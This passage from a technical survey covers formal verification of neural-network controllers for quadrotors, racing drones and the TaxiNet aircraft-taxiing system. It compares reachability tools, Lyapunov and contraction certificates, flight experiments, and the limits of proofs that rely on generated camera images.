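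Huang and colleagues tested the two improvements separately on the quadrotor. When the starting positions and velocities were within 0.05 of zero, every version of the tool finished in four to six minutes. Over the full range, within 0.4 of zero, only the version with both improvements and fourth-order polynomials finished. The Bernstein polynomials were essential for this, even though POLAR chose them for only about 3 per cent of the neurons. The leftover interval for the altitude was 3.7 centimetres wide at the end, almost a third of the goal's width.

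### How long the proof takes

The 2021 paper and the 2026 competition use the same starting set, equations and network size, so their results concern the same task. The table also includes the 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues, whose POLAR-Express is a parallel version of POLAR.

| Tool and year of report | Result for the full starting set | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| POLAR, 2021 | Proved | 1,271 s on one core |
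| POLAR-Express, 2023 | Proved | 1,007 s on one thread, 529 s on twelve |
| CORA, 2023 | Computed sets missed simulated flights | 2,219 s |
| JuliaReach, 2023 | Unknown, sets blew up after 25 steps | 61 s |
| CORA, 2026 | Proved | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach, 2026 | Proved, in 1,024 pieces | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach, 2026 | Unknown | 10 s |

The POLAR time comes from a version of the paper revised in 2022 or later. It is still a large improvement on earlier tools. Verisig 2.0 needed more than five hours for the first three steps, and at the fourth step its error intervals were about 10¹⁵ wide.

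CORA took 33 seconds and POLAR took 1,271, about 38 times as long, but some of that difference comes from the hardware. POLAR ran on one core of a six-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, while CORA ran on the competition's 64-core server with 995 gigabytes. CROWN-Reach ran on the same server as CORA and still took about 100 times as long, so hardware does not explain that difference.

The 2023 result for CORA is more worrying than a slow time, because a computed set that misses a simulated flight is not an over-approximation and cannot support a proof. Sasaki and colleagues do not discuss this problem in their 2026 report, though they show CORA's new sets together with simulated flights. CROWN-Reach and POLAR proved the same property by other methods, so there is good reason to believe it holds, but the claim that CORA can prove it in only 33 seconds depends on CORA being correct.

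JuliaReach could prove the property only when the starting positions and velocities were within 0.004 of zero. That set is a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, so it has a trillionth of the volume. The fourth tool in the competition, immrax, has no quadrotor result.

Analyzing the network took only about a tenth of the computing time on the racing car, but four fifths of POLAR-Express's single-threaded time on the quadrotor, because there were no rays to split the computation. The size of the starting set still matters more than the size of the network. POLAR proved the property for networks with up to five layers or 200 neurons per layer when the starting set was within 0.05 of zero, but its running time rose rapidly as the starting set grew.

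A smaller benchmark shows how much the number of variables matters. In it, a six-variable quadrotor model follows a moving reference point, using a network that chooses from a fixed list of commands. The drone starts within 5 centimetres of the point and must stay within 32 centimetres of it along each axis for six seconds. POLAR-Express proved in 13 seconds that it does.

### From five seconds to a permanent hover

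A proof over five seconds says nothing about the sixth. To show that the drone settles at a hover and stays there, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V. Let x* be the hover state, let g(x) be the state one step after x, and let S be the set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ, where ρ is a chosen number. The conditions are

V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S,

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S,

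where κ is a small positive number. If κ is 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at every step, so after 44 steps it is below 1 per cent of where it began.

The set S has to be a level set of V because the drone can leave other regions even if V decreases throughout them. If V decreases everywhere in a box, for example, the drone could still fly out through one side, and nothing is known about what happens outside. If S lies entirely inside the box, the drone can't leave S, because V would have to rise above ρ. S is then invariant and lies within the region of attraction.

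The network must also give exactly the right command at the hover state. In the lane-keeping example, the network's error of up to 0.05 meant that the car might never settle on the centre line. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, avoid this by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct hover command:

π(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*,

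where φ is the network and u* is the command that holds the drone still. They then limit the result to what the motors can deliver.

A verifier checks the conditions by branch and bound. It computes an upper bound on V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) over a box of states. If the bound is zero or less, every state in the box passes. Otherwise the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the check on each. The proof is complete when every box has passed.

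States near the target are the hardest to check. Take the lane-keeping car with no network error, so that the next position is 0.9x, and let V = x² and κ = 0.1. The third condition becomes 0.81x² ≤ 0.9x², which is true everywhere. But a tool that bounds the two sides separately over positions from a to b needs

0.81b² ≤ 0.9a²,

so b can be at most 5.4 per cent larger than a. Covering the positions from 1 metre down to 1 centimetre takes 88 boxes, going down to 1 millimetre takes another 44, and no finite number reaches the line itself. Better tools keep track of the fact that both sides depend on the same x, but they still have little room for error. The true margin is 0.09x², which is 0.09 at 1 metre and only 0.000009 at 1 centimetre.

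### A certificate for the wrong drone

To their knowledge, Dai and colleagues were the first to train a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function that proves it stable. They built both from leaky ReLU neurons, whose output follows one straight line for positive inputs and another for negative ones. A network of these neurons is piecewise linear, and a mixed-integer program can search all of the pieces for the state that most violates a Lyapunov condition. Such a program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each neuron has a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on which line is in use.

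If the worst violation is zero, the conditions hold throughout the box. In practice, the group accepted violations of about a millionth because of the solver's rounding. If the violation is larger, training continues, using the violating state to improve the two networks. The search is exact, but in the worst case the computation it needs doubles with every added neuron.

This method also requires the plant to be piecewise linear, but a quadrotor's equations contain sines and cosines. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a third network to imitate the equations and proved stability for that network. They then ran simulations on the original equations, which the proof does not cover.

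For a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, with six state variables, the neural controller reached hover from 9,996 of 10,000 random starting states. A linear-quadratic regulator, the standard controller designed from a linear approximation of the equations of motion, reached it from 8,078. The regulator often commanded more thrust than the motors could supply, so part of the neural controller's advantage came from being trained with the motor limits included.

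The full quadrotor with twelve variables was much harder. The solver could handle only small networks, and the ones for the plant, controller and Lyapunov function V had 80 hidden neurons in total. The learned plant was therefore less accurate, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ in the other examples. V always decreased in flights simulated with the learned plant, as the proof requires, but sometimes increased when the physical equations were used from the same starting states.

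The drone still reached the hover every time, so the controller may well be stable. But the proof does not show that it is, because V is not a Lyapunov function for the physical equations. Dai and colleagues compare this to designing an ordinary controller from a linear approximation, where the same thing can happen. This is a fair defence of the controller, but it also means the proof has the same weakness as the older method.

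A bound on the learned plant's error would repair part of the proof. Suppose that its prediction for one step is never wrong by more than δ, and that V changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. After one step on the real equations, V is then at most

(1 − κ)V(x) + Lδ,

which is less than V(x) only where V(x) > Lδ/κ. This would prove that the drone gets close to the hover, though not that it settles there exactly. If Lδ/κ is larger than ρ, it proves nothing. The mean squared error cannot supply δ, because it is only an average over samples.

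### Proofs on the drone's own equations

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, did not need the learned plant. They extended alpha-beta-CROWN to bound sines, cosines and other nonlinear functions, so the tool could check the quadrotor's equations directly. It also runs on graphics processors, which can bound many boxes at once.

They changed what the verifier has to prove as well. Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in a box B, then took the largest level set that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues require less. Every state in B must satisfy one of two conditions:

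- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the region they want to certify; or
- V decreases by the required fraction and the next state is still in B.

The certified region is then the part of B where V(x) < ρ, and it can reach the sides of the box. In the paper's example, a point in the plane moves to 0.9 times its position at every step, and V is the squared distance from the target. If B is a square centred on the target, the new method can certify all of it, while the older one certifies only the largest circle inside, which is 79 per cent of the area. The difference grows quickly with dimension. The largest ball inside a cube fills about 8 per cent of it in six dimensions and 0.03 per cent in twelve.

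The two conditions also give branch and bound a second way to finish with a box, which is to discard it if V is at least ρ throughout. This doesn't help near the target, so the group made the tool prioritize cuts through the target there. The tool repeats the whole check with different values of ρ to find the largest region it can verify.

Training also took less computation. Dai and colleagues repeatedly ran the exact solver to find violations, whereas Yang and colleagues used a gradient search and ran the verifier only after training. The change in conditions was essential for the planar quadrotor. When Yang and colleagues required V to decrease throughout the box, the gradient search always found a violation, so there was no point in running the verifier.

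The group also proved stability for a planar quadrotor whose controller does not receive the exact state. The quadrotor measures the distance to the ground along six lidar rays and has to hold a height of one metre. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from these readings. The proof has to cover the estimation error as well as the true state, because a good controller can still fail if it acts on a bad estimate.

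| Work | Quadrotor | Variables in the proof | Plant in the proof | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dai and colleagues | Planar | 6 | Learned network | About 1 day, with training |
| Dai and colleagues | Full | 12 | Learned network | About 3 days, with training |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar | 6 | Physical equations | 1.1 hours, verification only |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar, with lidar | 8 | Physical equations | 8.9 hours, verification only |

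For these controllers, the permanent guarantees apply only to simplified drone models. The proofs that cover the physical equations of a full quadrotor hold for only five seconds. Yang and colleagues name the number of dimensions as the main remaining obstacle.

They also found that a verifier Wu and colleagues published in 2023 had skipped parts of the box when checking a planar aircraft with six variables. With the error corrected, the earlier method failed on that aircraft. Like CORA's missed flights, this is a reason to have a second tool check any important proof.

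### Finding a larger region of attraction

A region of attraction is of little practical use if the drone rarely starts inside it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train the controller and Lyapunov function to make the region as large as possible. Their method uses a theorem by Zubov, which describes the exact boundary of the region. With the target at zero, they define

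W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral runs over the whole future flight from x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up how far the system is from its target and for how long. If the system settles fast enough for the total to be finite, W is less than 1. If it never settles, the total is infinite and W equals 1.

A system with one variable shows how this works. Let x′ = −x + x³, which settles at zero from any start between −1 and 1 and from nowhere else. With a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives

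W(x) = x²/(2 − x²).

This is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9, and exactly 1 at the edge of the region.

In the first stage of training, Li and colleagues use the current estimate of W to choose training states both inside the estimated region and outside it, where W is as close to 1 as possible. Random sampling would mostly miss the inside. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training box. Li and colleagues also enlarge the box during training so that it contains the states that successful runs pass through on their way to the target. In the second stage, a gradient search looks for violations of the Lyapunov condition, and training removes them.

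Their verifier works in continuous time, so it checks that V decreases at every instant along the flight. It leaves out a small level set around the target, partly because the trained V is not exactly zero there. This avoids the hardest boxes but gives a weaker result, that the system reaches a small neighbourhood of the target and stays in it. That is enough for most practical purposes. The proof also assumes, as immrax does, that the controller responds continuously.

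Across their test systems, Li and colleagues report regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. In six dimensions, a region only about seven times as wide in every direction has 150,000 times the volume. For the systems they could formally verify, alpha-beta-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an older general-purpose solver.

All of these certificates concern a single target state, but a drone often has to follow a moving path. A contraction certificate covers this case by proving that any two flights get closer together. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed loop at a state, and let M be a positive definite matrix, which may vary with the state and defines how to measure distance. The condition is

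JᵀM + MJ + M′ ≤ −2λM,

where M′ is the rate of change of M along the flight and λ is a positive number. The inequality means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. If it holds throughout a region that contains both flights and the shortest path between them, the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). When one of the two flights is the intended path, the drone converges to it.

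The condition is harder to check than a Lyapunov condition because it must hold in every direction at every state, and because the verifier has to bound the network's derivatives as well as its output. Li and colleagues extended alpha-beta-CROWN to bound such derivatives for their continuous-time proofs.

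## Neural controllers on real quadrotors

Researchers have also flown neural controllers on real quadrotors, but with weaker guarantees than those they have proved for models of drones. Some of the networks flew with no proof. In other experiments, the proof covers only one learned term inside a conventional controller, or the expert controller that the network learned to copy. A drone-racing experiment came closest to a guarantee for the whole control loop, but its certificate applies to a list of commands, not to the network that produced them.

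### Networks that command the motors directly

A quadrotor usually has an inner loop, a fast conventional controller that adjusts the motors to follow commands from a slower outer loop. The inner loop corrects many small modelling errors, so a network that only sends it commands can be somewhat inaccurate and still work. The inner loop also prevents the network from using the motors to their limits.

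Delft University of Technology and the European Space Agency removed this protection in steps. In *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations*, Li, Öztürk and colleagues (2019) used a solver to compute more than 200,000 near-optimal flights offline, then trained a network to reproduce the solver's commands. They flew the network on a Parrot Bebop, a small consumer drone. The network controlled only motion in a vertical plane, and a conventional inner loop carried out its thrust and pitch acceleration commands.

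Ferede, de Croon and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control*, removed the inner control loop. Their network takes the drone's full state, including the speed of each rotor, and outputs four motor speeds. They trained it on energy-optimal flights and had a Bebop fly ten laps of a 3 by 4 metre rectangle. In simulation, the drone reached each corner without overshooting, but in the laboratory it lost height on the forward leg, sped up and overshot the next corner.

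To find the cause, the group compared the turning moments on the real drone with those in the model. The real drone had an extra pitch moment, which changed slowly and mostly pushed the nose down. The group then computed another 100,000 optimal flights, each with a different constant moment added, and trained a second network with three extra inputs for the unmodelled roll, pitch and yaw moments. In flight, the drone estimates these by subtracting the moments the model predicts from those its gyroscope readings imply.

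The second network overshot much less, and it also flew the track with a weight attached to one side of the drone. Both networks had the same mean squared error in training, about 0.0003, so the first network's poor flying could not be predicted from that error. The correction works only for errors that change slowly, because the training assumed constant moments and a filter delays the estimate. Even with the correction, the real flights took more time and energy than the simulated ones. The group did not prove that the loop is stable.

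The next step was to fly faster. Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, trained networks to minimise

(1 − ε)T + ε ∫ ‖u‖² dt,

where T is the flight time, u the motor commands and ε a number from 0 to 1. At ε = 1 the network saves energy and its commands change smoothly. At ε = 0 it cares only about time, and the ideal commands jump between the motors' limits, which are harder for a network to learn.

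| ε | Typical error in the network's commands |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.12% |
| 0.5 | 1.43% |
| 0.2 | 2.29% |
| 0.1 | 3.35% |
| 0 | 8.37% |

In simulation, the drone became hard to keep stable at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0. The simulator used the same equations as the training data and added no disturbances, so the network's own errors were enough to cause this. Near-time-optimal flight leaves little spare thrust for correcting errors because at least one rotor is always at its limit. The group concluded that such a flight can tolerate an average error of at most about 3.35 per cent. Because ε and the error changed together in these tests, they do not show that a gentler controller would fail at 3.35 per cent.

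The motors' top speed also matters more in fast flight, and it drops as the battery drains. The group found that a network trained with the wrong motor speed limit flies less robustly, so they built one that adapts to a limit estimated on board. Their networks flew a 4 by 3 metre track about as fast as a conventional planner and controller, again without a proof.

### Predicting where the drone will cross a gate

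Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* that simulations alone may not be enough to certify networks of this kind. Their method calculates how a small change in the drone's starting state affects its state when it reaches a gate. An ordinary Taylor polynomial can predict the state after a fixed time, but different starts reach the gate at different times. The group therefore also expands the flight in time, solves for when the drone crosses the gate's plane, and substitutes that time back into the expansion. This gives a polynomial that maps the starting deviation directly to the crossing state. Engineers can also use it to compute the average and spread of the crossings without simulating each flight.

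A simple case shows what the polynomial can and can't establish. Suppose a drone is 3 metres from the gate, flying towards it at 3 + s metres per second and climbing at 0.3 metres per second. It crosses the plane after 3/(3 + s) seconds, having climbed

0.9/(3 + s) = 0.3 − 0.1s + 0.033s² − …

metres. This series converges when s is between −3 and 3, and the limit makes sense, since at s = −3 the drone never reaches the gate. But at s = −2 the series still converges, and the drone crosses 0.9 metres above its starting height. If the top of the gate is only half a metre above that height, the drone misses.

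The group uses the radius of convergence as a confidence bound on each starting variable. In 10,000 simulated perturbations of each variable, the network always tolerated deviations larger than this radius. That is encouraging but not a proof. As the example shows, the polynomial is valid within the radius, but engineers still have to check that the predicted crossing lies inside the gate. The radius applies to one variable at a time, and it is itself an estimate, because the theorem behind it needs infinitely many terms and the drone calculation stops at the seventh order. Unlike the Taylor models in the racing-car proofs, the polynomial has no guaranteed error bound. The group applied the method to a small new network in simulation and did not fly that network.

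### A bounded network inside a conventional controller

Air pushed down by the rotors gives a drone extra lift near the ground, which makes smooth landings difficult. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict this force and other aerodynamic effects, and used a conventional controller for the rest.

Let e be the position error and define s = e′ + Λe, where Λ is a positive definite matrix. If s stays at zero, e shrinks exponentially. The controller chooses the rotor force so that, after subtracting the network's prediction, the drone obeys

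m s′ + K s = ε,

where m is the mass, K is a matrix of gains and ε is now the difference between the real aerodynamic force and the prediction. With a perfect prediction, s dies away. With an imperfect one, it shrinks until the gains balance the leftover force.

The aerodynamic force depends on the motor speeds, so the network takes the motor command as an input, but the controller uses the network's output to choose that command. Neural Lander gives the network the previous command, computes a new one, and repeats. Whether the commands converge depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. Suppose the command u must satisfy u = 10 − f(u), where f(u) is the network's output. If f(u) = 0.5u, starting from zero gives 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching the solution, 6.67. If f(u) = 1.5u, the solution is 4, but the sequence runs 10, −5,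 17.5 and its distance from 4 grows without limit.

The group controls the network's Lipschitz constant during training. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix and then replaces negative values with zero. Replacing negative values never increases the distance between two inputs, so the constant is at most the product of each matrix's largest stretching factor. Spectral normalisation rescales the matrices so that this product equals a chosen number.

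With a Lyapunov function, the group proved that the position error converges to within

ε_m / (λ_Λ (λ_K − Lρ)).

Here ε_m is the largest prediction error, λ_Λ and λ_K are the smallest eigenvalues of Λ and K, L is the Lipschitz constant, and ρ limits how fast the commands change. The network can be any size, because the proof uses only L and ε_m.

The weak point is ε_m. Spectral normalisation limits how sharply the prediction can change but not how wrong it can be, so the proof assumes that an error bound exists. The group supports this assumption by citing research on how well networks generalise. The proof also assumes that each change in the command is at most ρ times the size of s, but the argument for this gives only a small constant bound, which does not shrink with s. A constant bound would still keep the error small, but the final error could be larger than the formula gives.

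The flight tests used an Intel Aero drone weighing 1.47 kilograms and a network trained on a few minutes of manual flying. Without the network, the same controller left the drone 13 centimetres above its target height when landing. Adding the network removed this error. On an oval path that passed partly over a table, the network cut the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. Spectral normalisation, which limits the network's Lipschitz constant, was useful in practice as well as in the proof, because a version without it sometimes produced unexpected commands that led to a crash.

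### Copying a controller that has a guarantee

Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans the next few seconds and applies only the first command of each plan. Robust tube MPC adds a simple feedback rule that keeps the drone close to the plan:

u = ū + K(x − x̄),

where x̄ and ū are the planned state and command. The tube is a region around the plan that the drone cannot leave under any disturbance within a stated bound. In the lane-keeping example, the car stays within 5 centimetres of the centre line once it is that close. If the same holds around any planned path and there is a kerb 1 metre from the line, a plan that stays within 95 centimetres of the line is safe.

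All this planning takes a lot of computation, so Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation*, train a small network to copy the expert. A network trained only on the expert's own flight does not learn what to do after a gust. At each step of the flight, they therefore add states from the edge of the tube to the training data, and use the feedback rule to find the right command for each with little extra computation. For an eight-variable drone model, taking the centre of every face of a box around the tube adds 16 states per step.

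The simulated tests used a seven-second figure of eight, with sideways and vertical forces of 25 to 30 per cent of the drone's weight. Networks trained on a single demonstration plus the extra states stayed within the limits in at least 99.9 per cent of runs. Plain imitation never succeeded, even with 20 to 30 demonstrations. Adding random disturbances to the training flights raised its success rate to 98.7 per cent but required many more demonstrations.

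On the real drone, a network trained on one simulated demonstration followed its path through wind from an array of leaf blowers, though with visible height errors. Another learned a full flip from two demonstrations in under 100 seconds of training. These flights show that the method works outside the simulator, but the guarantee covers only the expert. Extending it to the network would require a proof that the difference between the network's commands and the expert's is small enough to count as part of the allowed disturbance. Tagliabue and How treat this difference as a disturbance but do not bound it. They also estimate the tube from randomly sampled disturbances, which could miss a rare bad sequence.

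### Certified starting points for a drone race

*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies from which states a drone can overtake another and fly through a gate without entering the other's downwash. In this reach-avoid problem, let r(x) be positive when the drone is in the goal set and c(x) positive when it is safe. The score of a flight that ends at step t is the smaller of r at step t and the lowest c up to then, so a positive score means the drone arrived safely. The value V(x) is the best score the drone can guarantee from x under the worst disturbance.

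This value can jump, which makes it hard for a network to learn. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the state moves by

x(k+1) = 1.01x(k) + 0.01(u + d),

with |u| at most 1 and |d| at most 0.5. The goal is to get below −1 without going below −2. From just under 0.5, the controller can slowly win against the disturbance and reach the goal with a score of about 0.5. From 0.5 it never makes progress, and the score is −1.5.

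The new value function multiplies r and c at step t by γᵗ, where γ is less than 1. This doesn't change the sign of any flight's score, so the set of states with a positive value stays the same. But a flight that takes a very long time now scores almost zero, and the value falls smoothly to zero as x approaches 0.5. The new value function is Lipschitz continuous whenever γ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1.

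The learned value is still only an estimate. In simulation, the learned controller succeeded from 89 per cent of the states that it marked as winnable. To certify a state, the group runs the controller once from there without disturbances and records its commands. They then bound how far any other flight using those same commands can drift. If nearby starts are within a distance a and disturbances are at most b, the drift after t steps is at most

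Lᵗa + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)Mb,

where L and M limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the disturbance. If the recorded flight reaches the goal and stays safe by more than this drift allows, every start within a is certified. The bound is quick to compute but grows fast. With L = 1.05, the initial uncertainty doubles in 15 steps, the length of the drone certificate. A slower method gives tighter results by solving a small optimisation problem for the worst case of each constraint, and it can still run during flight.

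The certificate proves only that the recorded commands bring the drone to the goal, not that the network will do so when it reacts to new measurements. In simulation, the network succeeded in every run from the certified set. The model also leaves out tilt and motor delay, treating each drone as a point whose acceleration the controller sets directly, up to 1 metre per second squared.

The group tested the learned controller from 50 certified starting states with two Crazyflies, which are palm-sized research drones, and reports that it overtook successfully from all of them. That result excludes a few crashes that the group attributes to low batteries and to daylight interfering with the motion-capture cameras. Excluding them is reasonable when testing the overtaking manoeuvre, but a proof that assumes full thrust and a known position does not cover a drone that loses either.

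### From the equations to the flight computer

Even a drone with a charged battery and working cameras breaks the assumptions of these proofs, because commands take time to arrive. This delay matters most for aggressive controllers. In the lane-keeping example, a command of −10x would bring the car to the line in one step if it arrived immediately. If it arrives one step late, a car that starts 1 metre away moves to 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1 metre, and never settles. The gentler command −x still works with the same delay. A stability margin at hover is also a poor guide to the rest of the flight. Li, Öztürk and colleagues calculated that their drone could hover with delays of up to 63.8 milliseconds, but in simulated fast flight, a delay of 36 milliseconds was enough to stop it from following its path or hovering at the end.

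Motors also add lag, because a rotor approaches its commanded speed gradually. The Delft models include this lag, with a time constant of 60 milliseconds in Ferede and colleagues' paper and 30 milliseconds in Origer and colleagues' later one, although both used a Bebop 1. After 30 milliseconds, a rotor has made 39 per cent of the commanded change in speed with the first value and 63 per cent with the second. Including the lag in a proof adds four rotor speeds to the twelve variables that are already difficult for verifiers to handle.

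The proofs also depend on the drone's state, which the drone has to estimate. The Delft drones, Neural Lander and the racing Crazyflies relied on motion-capture cameras in the laboratory, which measure position much more accurately than most drones can outdoors. The racing certificate tolerates some error in the starting state, but a network that keeps reacting to measurements needs a proof that covers errors at every step.

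Finally, flight computers round numbers, and Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) show in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that even a tiny error can invalidate a correct proof. Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a speed v every T seconds and can only move forwards. In exact arithmetic, it stays safe if it always chooses v so that p − Tv is at least zero. But when the robot is touching the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and any rounding error that makes the speed positive causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still carry the robot to the wall. The robot has to be able to reverse. Then, if the error is at most δ, it can stay safe by choosing v so that p − T(v + δ) is at least zero.

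Their method first checks that every state has a safe command whatever the error, and then that the network always chooses one. Earlier work had proved a rule for adaptive cruise control safe, but the rule failed the first check because it relied on braking at exactly full strength. After correcting the rule, they proved that a network with 256 neurons keeps the car safe forever, even if the network's acceleration command is wrong by up to 1.0. The proof took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the original rule without errors. A second tool then turned the network into code whose rounding error stays within that limit. Errors in the brakes have to fit within the same limit.

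Teuber and colleagues did the same for two aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but not for a quadrotor. To use their method on a quadrotor, engineers would first need a control rule proven to keep it safe indefinitely.

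## Proofs with a camera in the loop: aircraft taxiing with TaxiNet

Most of the quadrotor proofs assume the network receives the drone's exact state, and the racing-car proofs use an equation to calculate lidar readings from the car's position and heading. Nobody has such an equation for a camera. A camera at the same spot on a runway takes different pictures at noon and four o'clock, because pixel brightness also depends on the weather, the shadows and the wear on the paint. A proof has to cover every image the camera could take, so researchers first have to specify which images those are.

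Much of the work on this problem concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline while taxiing. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the system. The network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, the angle between its direction and the line. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

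Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use the steering law

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with p in metres and the angles in degrees. An aircraft 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead steers 3.7 degrees back towards the line. As it turns, the θ term reduces the steering, which limits the overshoot.

The law acts on the network's estimates, so a small but steady error is enough to break the requirement. If the heading estimate is always 2.5 degrees too high, the aircraft stops turning only when 0.74p + 0.44 × 2.5 = 0, which leaves it 1.5 metres from the line.

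### Searching for failures in a simulator

Fremont's group, from the University of California and Boeing, tested TaxiNet in X-Plane, a flight simulator that renders the camera images and models the aircraft's motion. They varied the starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. Some runs started as far as 8 metres from the centreline, so the group allowed the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it, after which it had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The aircraft met this requirement in only 55 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and in 9 per cent it left the runway.

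The group then repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused the failures, not the steering.

Plotting the results against the test conditions helped explain the failures. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was surprising because the images were bright and sharp. The group noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon failures caused by shadows disappeared.

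They then retrained the network several times, always with the same number of images as the original.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| More evenly spread sample | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The new training images came from the same range of conditions as the tests, so these figures may not hold in other conditions. Trying to fix one weakness also made others worse. The network retrained with extra images of the crossing still strayed several metres from the line there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the group continued training the network that had scored 82 per cent, using 20 per cent more images, all of the crossing. Its score fell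 to 73 per cent. Fremont and colleagues describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype not intended for deployment, and say a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz's group, at Stanford, wanted a proof instead of a list of failures. They studied a smaller network for the same task, often called TinyTaxiNet. It takes a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, so its input is 128 numbers instead of the 216,000 in a colour image of 200 by 360 pixels. Even so, splitting each pixel's range in half would produce 2¹²⁸ boxes to check, about 3 × 10³⁸, and nearly all of them would contain images that look nothing like a runway.

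The group solved this by training a second network, the generator, to draw the image that the camera would take. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to produce images that another network can't tell from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading and two extra numbers, z₁ and z₂, which represent differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The group trained it on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Most verifiers can't handle the original generator's form, so the group trained a simpler network to copy it.

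They then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The result is a single network with four inputs, p, θ, z₁ and z₂, in which the image is an internal layer. A verifier can bound the steering angle over a range of these inputs, as it can for a controller that receives the state directly.

The group divided the range of positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, the verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle that any state in the cell and any allowed z₁ and z₂ can produce. The next state follows from

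p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where the speed v is 5 metres per second, L is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and Δt is the time step. Substituting the extreme values gives a box of possible next states, and every cell that the box touches counts as reachable.

The first property is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline. Katz and colleagues marked every cell beyond the edges, then repeatedly marked every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked one, until there were none left to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never reach a marked one, so the proof holds for any length of time. The paper shows the proved states on a map but gives no percentage. The proved states cover every position on the runway when the heading error is reasonably small. In the unproved runway states, the aircraft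 is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn back.

The second property is that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. The group computed which cells the aircraft could reach at each step, starting from every position on the runway and every heading error up to 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells had shrunk to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing, so it is invariant. An aircraft that starts at the edge and points 10 degrees outwards still crosses the edge before it comes back, so this result does not replace the first, and neither property is Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

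### Which images the proof covers

Both guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. The group also restricted z₁ and z₂ to between −0.8 and 0.8, because values nearer −1 or 1 often produced visibly flawed images.

To check the generator, Katz and colleagues computed how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could draw for the same state. Even the worst match differed only slightly, in the angle of the runway's edge line. The matches are close but not exact, so the proof may not cover even the images used to train the generator. Small differences can matter, since earlier research found sequences of image noise that made a taxiing network steer the aircraft off the runway.

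Conditions missing from the training data are a bigger problem. A generator cannot be relied on to draw the aircraft's shadow, early-morning light or a runway crossing unless its training images include them. These were the causes of failure that Fremont's group found. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, turn the premise into an explicit assumption. Let h(s, ω) be the real image in state s and surroundings ω, and let g(s, z) be a generated one. For every s and ω, they assume that there is some z with

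‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

Their guarantee then covers every image within ε of a generated one, which solves the problem of inexact matches if ε is large enough. However, they report no measured value of ε.

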